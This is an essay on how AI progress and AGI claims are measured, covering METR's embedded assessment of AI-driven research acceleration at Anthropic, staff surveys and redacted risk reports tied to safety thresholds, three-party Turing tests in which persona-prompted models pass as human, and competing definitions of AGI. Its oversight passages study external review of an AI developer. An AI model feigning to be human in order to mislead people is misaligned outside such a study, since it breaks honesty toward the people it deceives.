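Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked whether the extra coding led to more releases and downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of releases (finished versions that people can install) rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap between activity and releases suggests that much of the new code was preparatory, experimental or not very good. Downloads are harder to interpret, because people can use only so much software. Even if developers published twice as many good programs, users might download about as many as before.

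Code output has grown even more at Anthropic, where each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered what this increase implies for research. He argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, every standard economic model he considered implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree.

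Much depends on the assumption about quality. In a simple model of the kind economists use,

growth in research = (growth in useful code)^α

where α is between 0 and 1 and describes how much research depends on code rather than on everything else, such as having ideas and waiting for experiments to run. If α is 0.5 and all the new code is useful, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research. If only three times as much of the code is useful, the answer is about 1.7. Kwa's conclusion could therefore be right or wrong depending on how many of the lines anybody needed, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

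### Asking the staff

Anthropic also surveys its employees and has used their answers in safety decisions. Its safety policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored close to the maximum on the company's automated tests of AI research, so these tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed the threshold. For the model's system card (a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks), Anthropic questioned 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude Code. Their median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity, and their mean estimate was that it more than tripled it. Two of them described it, with caveats, as a nearly complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, but none thought it had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic concluded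 the same.

Hjalmar Wijk of METR, in a thread reposted in wunan's LessWrong shortform, suspected that the productivity figures were inflated, but pointed out that if they were accurate, Anthropic had offered very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration of AI research soon. He had good reason to be suspicious, because heavy users are the people you would expect to find AI most helpful. The other answer could be biased in the opposite direction, because the staff presumably knew that crossing the threshold would mean more precautions and more work for their employer.

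Eighteen people is also a small sample. If 15% of Anthropic's staff thought the model had crossed the threshold, 18 employees picked at random would still all say no about one time in twenty (0.85^18 is about 0.05), and these 18 weren't picked at random.

Anthropic used a similar survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, question framing and coarse answer choices, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the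 model had automated any key field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR adds that this agreement did not extend to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

With Mythos, staff estimates of the productivity gain rose to about four times. In the most straightforward sense, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical employees work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considers this very unlikely. An employee who says "four times" might mean something weaker, for example that she finishes four times as many small programs, three in four of which she would never have started without Claude.

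In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" while people supervise. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the rater had always exaggerated Claude's role by the same amount, the February figure would have been high too. But the index could still overstate the rise if the rater changed, or if people started writing up their projects in a way that gave Claude more credit. Anthropic could check this by asking outsiders to rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings.

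In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A share can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, and the tasks easiest to hand over have probably gone first.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

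METR had much better access between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when four of its researchers worked at Anthropic. It published their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, and the company's spending on AI agents. They also saw records of efficiency improvements in Anthropic's training methods. Anthropic gave them most of what they asked for, but it withheld a few things it considered too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

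METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models that took different tests. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate includes models that the public has never used. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the last finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, because METR's includes the newer models. So insiders had evidence of faster progress that nobody else had.

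The size of the speedup is less clear. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives two of METR's possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

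A ratio of this kind also depends on the scale. Suppose a company's models go from 100 to 110 points in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The company has doubled its pace only if each point above 110 represents as much progress as each point below it. We can check a temperature scale by measuring heat, but nobody has an independent measure of capability to check the index against.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come simply from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. Its best guess is that using AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it treats this figure as very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled, the 80% estimate means that AI adds 0.8 of the old pace, so without AI Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

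Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Those who used the best unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity differs from a whole company's pace.

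But the 12 and the 2 could be consistent. In the simple model above, with productivity in place of code, twelvefold productivity would double the pace of progress if α were about 0.28. Such a low value isn't absurd, since AI progress also depends on computing power, and researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments to run. If α were 0.5, twelvefold productivity would make progress 3.5 times as fast, and staff would need only fourfold productivity to double the pace. Nobody has measured α at Anthropic, so we can't tell from the benchmark results whether employees overestimated their productivity by a factor of three or not at all.

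METR's sources told it that people at Anthropic still mostly do the research, with AI assisting them, though METR also saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own. METR found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as new information came in.

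The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast these with the "messy" tasks on which METR's finding might not hold. Writing a proof or a program that has to pass a test is well specified, but deciding which research is worth doing is not, and neither is most of a manager's work. METR lists other reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration, including that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. But it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some of the growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

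### What the public was not allowed to see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

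Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how the company stands against its safety policy.

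His argument is reasonable for a new training method. It applies less well to evidence that competitors could gather from their own employees, such as how many tasks researchers hand over to Claude or how often they have to correct it. An outsider can't tell how much of the missing material was of each kind. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. News that its research had doubled in speed would probably please investors but might displease regulators.

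In August, Anthropic published a risk report in which it stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

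The gap between 1.97 and "not yet by a factor of 2" is tiny, but it matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. This somewhat supports Jacob Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic tone down their concerns in public, although one cautious phrase in one report is far from proving it.

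Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could decline to do so next time, which gives METR a reason to be polite. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models. According to Mother Jones, METR said in its report that none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, and had acknowledged in May that some of them have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Anthropic compares such evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank can't choose its examiners or redact most of their findings.

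### What outsiders gain by going in

However, METR's researchers could start as sceptics, unlike Anthropic's employees. They thought a large acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of computing power, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. For the reasons given earlier, a sceptic's change of mind is much stronger evidence than an enthusiast's unchanged view. The researchers also examined data that don't depend on anyone's feelings, and compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones.

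METR's researchers were less independent of Anthropic than a separate laboratory would be. Anthropic's staff collected much of the data and helped analyse it, and METR worked especially closely with two Anthropic researchers. If those two had misunderstood something about an internal benchmark, METR might have made the same mistake. In Goldman's terms, METR's agreement is informative to the extent that its own researchers would have noticed such a mistake.

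Mowshowitz was puzzled that the report surprised so many people. Insiders had been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew was alarming, he writes, so readers should already have expected an alarming report. He has a point, since anyone who had dismissed the insiders entirely would have missed a real acceleration. But nobody could have told from the insiders' alarm alone whether AI had made Anthropic 1.3, 2 or 12 times as fast, which would have very different consequences, or whether other companies were speeding up in the same way. OpenAI's own data showed only a small speed-up, even though many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. They evidently found the AI useful, or at least the company had not stopped them from using it.

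Some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence could still be used for a proper test. METR saw the company's internal forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic could give those forecasts to a third party now and publish them after the model is released, when they would be of little use to competitors. Readers could then see how well the company's researchers understand their own progress, without relying on the word of the researchers or METR.

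## Tests by conversation

Most opinions about AGI start with talking to a model, which anyone can do, while few people can spend eleven weeks inside an AI company. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed using conversation as a test. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart.

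Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss. He argued that if we can't distinguish the two witnesses, we have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. Because the interrogator may ask about almost anything people do, Turing thought a machine would need very broad abilities to pass.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, though people often treat it as the pass mark. It is an easier standard than being indistinguishable from a person, which would mean interrogators were right only 50% of the time. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused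 its poor English and its ignorance.

### Five minutes and two witnesses

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in March 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's game with modern models. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw the conversations with both witnesses side by side and knew that one witness was a machine. A typical conversation had eight messages, none longer than 300 characters.

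The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In some games the instructions said little more than that the model was in a Turing test and had to seem human. In others they added the persona of a fairly introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had worked best of five in a trial run. They also tested GPT-4o without the persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

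| Machine witness | Students | Paid participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it was competing against, although a perfect imitation of a person should win only half the time. This is possible because interrogators choose whichever witness better fits their idea of a human being, and some humans fit it badly. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

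GPT-4o did no better on the test than ELIZA, a program that can't add. Since GPT-4o can explain calculus, the test doesn't rank systems by intelligence.

This is partly because interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the best clues that a witness was human was failing to answer something any AI should be able to answer, so a machine has to withhold many answers it could give. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". A model that correctly answered every question in forty languages would quickly be identified as a machine, although it would be closer to AGI than one that passed by making typos and chatting about homework.

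### Longer games and harder judges

Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute experiment with 205 new paid participants and games of exactly 15 minutes. GPT-5 won 59% of the time, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%, all with about 22 messages per conversation. Even with the extra time, people did no better than chance against the two language models. The difference between GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 is small enough to be chance, although GPT-5 came out a year later and is far better at mathematics and programming. The test is therefore close to saturation, at least with these judges, and can't measure how much AI has improved since 2024.

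Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up much less of its training data than English. They recorded this prediction before running the test in May 2026. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own instructions for the persona it would play, though the researchers told it roughly how long each answer should be. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

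These games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, so the extra time added little questioning. There were also so few judges that the result is compatible with people being right two times in three. Including a weak program like ELIZA would have shown whether the judges were paying attention, but no game did. The judges' mistakes did follow a pattern, however. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and were wrong more often than right when they relied on language. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of AI models.

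Judges with special knowledge may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's games, by contrast, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Those interrogators mostly asked about things that millions of people have written about, such as being in love. A climber, however, knows which details of a bad fall other climbers leave out. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology as judges. Some forecasting questions about AGI require a two-hour test.

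Speech is also harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best scored 63%. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) has since used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as interrogators in text conversations. A company could run such a test cheaply, but a model that fools another model wouldn't necessarily fool a person.

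### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its answers would be excellent, but it would only be looking them up, and all the intelligence would belong to the programmers.

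Nobody could build this machine, because the table grows too quickly. Suppose the interrogator has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn (an invented figure, and much too low). A table covering n turns then needs 1,000^n entries. In Jones and Bergen's shorter games, the interrogator sent each witness about four messages, which would require a trillion entries, few enough for a data centre to store. In the 15-minute games, the interrogator sent each witness about eleven, which would require 10^33. An hour at the same pace would require about 10^132, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour must therefore have some compact way of producing suitable answers to questions nobody prepared it for, which is at least part of what people mean by intelligence.

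The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects this reply in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He says that once we accept that an unintelligent system could behave correctly, it's an open question how large the system would need to be, and that language models show it needn't be bigger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Block proved that good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it can still be strong evidence, especially if the conversation is long and goes somewhere unexpected.

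### The ELIZA effect

Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave it a script that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was troubled that people confided in it, including his secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she did. The tendency to see understanding in a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect, and critics of the Turing test say it makes people poor judges of machines.

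The three-party game corrects for much of this. A judge who tends to see understanding in any witness will see it in both, and still has to choose between them. About three-quarters of interrogators chose the human over ELIZA, so they could tell a person from a program when the program was weak enough. Many of those who picked ELIZA as the human weren't impressed by it, but they had learned from ChatGPT to expect AI to be polite. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

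This answers the charge of gullibility but raises another problem. If people come to expect slang and typos from machines, a persona that wins today could lose next year even if the model hasn't changed. Scores from different years therefore aren't directly comparable.

### What a chat leaves out

A witness can get through fifteen minutes of chat without learning anything new or finishing a long piece of work. Similarly, someone who interviews well may still be unable to learn the accounting software or keep a project going for months.

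Turing's defenders can reply that the interrogator is free to ask about these things. She could invent a card game, explain the rules and play it with both witnesses. That would be a much better test of AGI, but few interrogators do anything so demanding, and nobody can fit a month's work into a conversation, so learning and long work need separate tests. Extra time doesn't help much if the judges keep making small talk. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real online group discussions from simulated ones, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference to their success.

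### Blinding and a control group

An insider who talks to an unreleased model and comes away impressed has run a Turing test with only one witness, which she knows is a machine. She probably helped to build it, and she chooses the questions. Similarly, Ezra Klein knew which work was the machine's when he judged a Deep Research report to be at least as good as what his own teams produced.

The formal test adds blinding, so judges don't know which answers come from the machine, and a control group for comparison. Jones and Bergen's human witnesses and ELIZA both serve as controls. Without ELIZA, a score of 50% might have meant only that the interrogators were guessing. The test also records judges' mistakes, which people need because they can't reliably tell how well they have judged. Among the paid participants, those who thought they had judged well were no more accurate than the others.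 Frequent chatbot users were no better at spotting a chatbot either.

An AI company could quite easily run a blind test on its own staff. A colleague could collect answers to 100 of an engineer's usual questions from the new model, the old model and a human expert, then remove the names and shuffle the answers. If the engineer still preferred the new model's answers, her enthusiasm would be much better evidence that the model had improved, though still weak evidence of AGI.

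### The claim in Nature

In February 2026, seven months before Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, four academics made a similar claim and gave an argument for it. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AGI already exists by reasonable standards, including Turing's. The other two academics are Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist (not the Bergen of the Turing test study), and the philosopher David Danks. The paper is an opinion piece in *Nature* and reports no new experiment.

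They start from the common definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They assume that individual humans have general intelligence, and explain it as breadth (ability in many domains) combined with depth (strong performance in each). They say there is no exact threshold, but that we can recognise clear cases of having general intelligence, such as a person, and of lacking it, such as a pocket calculator. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they don't require a system to be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people.

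Their other important premise is that we should judge machines as we judge each other. We infer that a colleague understands from what she says and does, without looking inside her head, and the more varied her achievements, the surer we become. So Chen and colleagues look for several levels of evidence instead of a single decisive test. The lowest is the ability to hold a conversation, and their opening, reproduced in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), cites GPT-4.5's 73%. The next level is expert achievement, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. Revolutionary discoveries would be stronger evidence still, but hardly any humans make those. Since the models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, Chen and colleagues conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current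 LLMs do, too."

The conversational evidence is the weakest part of the case, because GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games without the persona, and a brilliant mathematician who couldn't sound like a teenager would still be intelligent. The expert achievements provide most of the support.

Maudlin's best objection is to judging machines and people alike. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a grocery shop, he says, but not if you know that someone has been stocking the shelves with imitations. Where a thing comes from affects what you can infer from its appearance. We know of few ways for an unaided person to write a good legal essay without understanding law. A model trained on a large part of the internet might do it by adapting essays it has absorbed, so the same essay has a lower likelihood ratio for understanding when a model writes it.

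That doesn't make the ratio 1, and the ratio rises when the task is new. In *Well, That Happened Fast*, Tree of Woe quotes Chen and colleagues, who answer the charge that language models are "just parrots" by saying that current models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems. If they do, copying is a poor explanation, at least for mathematics. A conversation is not the best way to find out how far this extends to other kinds of unfamiliar problem.

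### Removing the requirements one by one

Chen and colleagues answer most objections by pointing to an intelligent being, real or imagined, with the same limitation as the machine. Language models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. The models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that spoke only when asked wouldn't either, and it could still be intelligent. They need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in one year. They make things up, but people have false memories too.

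Each reply is reasonable alone, but they are weaker together. A being can lack any one of these things and still be intelligent, but it doesn't follow that it can lack all of them. Hawking formed his own goals and learned physics from far less text than any language model is trained on. The oracle example doesn't help either, because no such being has ever been observed.

Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, notices that the definition also shifts. It first makes humans the standard by referring to the tasks a human can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias. They could say that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. Either answer would work, but they would then have to say which other exceptions they allow. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a different shift,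 from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

The word "can" is the more serious difficulty. No individual can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people do. A good lawyer usually can't diagnose a rash or design a bridge. A model can easily do a wider range of tasks than one person can today. But the lawyer could have become a doctor, and if she changes jobs she will learn her new employer's habits within months. A language model's main training normally ends before customers use it, so what it learns in use lasts only as long as somebody keeps its notes. If "can do" includes "can learn to do", the claim in Nature needs evidence that olympiad medals don't provide.

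### Performance and reliability

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that doing well on many tests isn't the same as being generally competent. They say researchers originally used "AGI" for systems that could cope flexibly with new situations, whereas tests leave out most of the complications of real life and companies can train their models for them. They cite medical studies in which models still answered accurately when important information was missing, which means the models were probably responding to something other than the disease. Small changes to the questions also made the models' answers unstable.

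Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. The researchers take this as proof that similar behaviour can hide different mental processes. But withholding judgement and answering confidently are different behaviours, and a better test would score that difference. Their evidence mostly supports harder tests of behaviour, which Chen and colleagues could accept without changing their method.

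Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that is a forecast, and companies can take years to make use of a capable machine. The original meaning of AGI doesn't settle much either, because an employer wouldn't care if a model met every modern standard but not the one researchers had in mind in 2007.

### Simulation

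The philosopher Edward Feser thinks that harder tests would make no difference. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he compares the definition in Nature to defining gold as a yellow metal. Pyrite is also yellow, so a miner can't use that definition to prove he has found gold. Similarly, he argues, a simulation of intelligence could do well at mathematics, language and science, so doing well at them can't show that a machine is intelligent. Feser takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

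He is right that the Turing test is about what would lead us to call a machine intelligent, which differs from what would make it intelligent. But he goes further and compares AI to stage magic. However convincing a trick is, we know it isn't real magic because the magician uses ordinary methods. He says computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meanings, so they can produce only mimicry.

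Feser's comparison with magicians works only if we know that physical methods can't produce understanding. Neurons also respond to physical and chemical signals, and nobody has explained how they produce understanding. Feser develops an answer in his book *Immortal Souls*, but a reader who doesn't share his view of the mind has little reason to accept the comparison. The argument also depends on what is being simulated. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated chess player makes real chess moves, and a correct proof is a proof whatever wrote it. Feser may be right if intelligence is like the storm, but if it is like chess, a good enough simulation of intelligence is actually intelligent.

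One of Feser's readers asked in the comments whether Feser thinks there is anything specific that computers will never be able to do. Without such a prediction, his view is compatible with a machine that does every job in an office, and no benchmark can count for or against his view.

### The same models under four definitions

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had claimed that AGI had arrived in 2023, well before any model passed the three-party game. Musser explains that they made this claim because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word requires a lot of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains a much broader ability. Musser points out that humans don't work this way, since people with brain damage can lose language and still play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language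 models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated.

This claim is easier to defend than the one in Nature because Agüera y Arcas allows a general system to be bad at most things. Chen and colleagues also require depth, so they need the olympiad medals as evidence, while he could have made his case with GPT-3's clumsy paragraphs. To meet the standard of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues would have to show that the models stay reliable when conditions change. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead accepted Chen and colleagues' standard, they could dispute little except whether the performances were deep or superficial. New evidence could change all three positions, but it would not change Feser's.

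The four can all agree on what GPT-4.5 typed in its five-minute conversations. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, AGI had arrived about three years before Brockman's welcome to the AGI era.

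## Tests by a profile of abilities

A machine can show many abilities in a conversation, but the judge doesn't score them separately. Some researchers have tried to replace the judge's overall impression with measurements. They either test a system in as many situations as possible or list the abilities that general intelligence requires and score each one.

### Every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the broadest measure. The DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected experts' definitions of intelligence and took one idea from them: an intelligent agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed it as a formula:

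Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be a program or a person pressing buttons. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Σ is the sum of the results over every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

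The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward choosing the simplest explanation. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

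The measure clearly separates general ability from narrow ability. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn much reward at chess but almost none elsewhere, so it would score below a crude program that just remembers which actions have earned reward. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

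Nobody can calculate an agent's score. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would have to check what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. The number of environments is also infinite. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample. Legg and Veness attempted a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but warned that building one is "not straightforward".

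The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and Deep Blue would appear quite intelligent. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the language is simple, but they admit they have no elegant solution.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Giving simpler environments more weight has odd results. Describing a hospital ward would take a very long program, so running one well would add almost nothing to an agent's score, which would depend almost entirely on its performance in tiny games. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the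 human brain specialises in information from human senses. If people might do badly on the test, it's hard to use it to tell when a machine has matched them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this definition as part of the original standard for AGI and see no evidence that current systems have met it. But the formula has no pass mark and nobody can compute the score, so it can't show that the systems fall short either.

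### Levels and percentiles

Sixteen years later, Legg helped write a framework that compares AI systems with people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions of AGI for Google DeepMind and proposed a grid called Levels of AGI. The grid rates a system on generality, the range of tasks it can do, and performance, how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

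At Level 1, "Emerging", a system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2, "Competent", requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 3, "Expert", requires at least the 90th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which uses the same scale, sets Level 4 at the 99th percentile and Level 5 above every human. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks.

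The levels make some disagreements about AGI easier to understand. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1 and OpenAI's standard of replacing human labour at Level 4, and they think Level 2 best fits most of the other definitions. So Agüera y Arcas could be right that AGI arrived in 2023 even if OpenAI is still far from what its Charter describes. Greg Brockman's claim about Astra would have been much clearer if he had specified a level from 1 to 5.

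However, a general system only has to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, so its rating depends on which tasks evaluators choose. Suppose they choose 100 tasks, and a system is at the 95th percentile on 60 of them and the 5th on the other 40. It qualifies as an Expert AGI if it can also learn new skills, an ability Morris and colleagues consider essential. If the evaluators add 30 more tasks that it does badly, 60 out of 130 is no longer most, and the system drops below Competent. Morris and colleagues say that unambiguous ratings will need a standard set of tasks, but they don't supply one.

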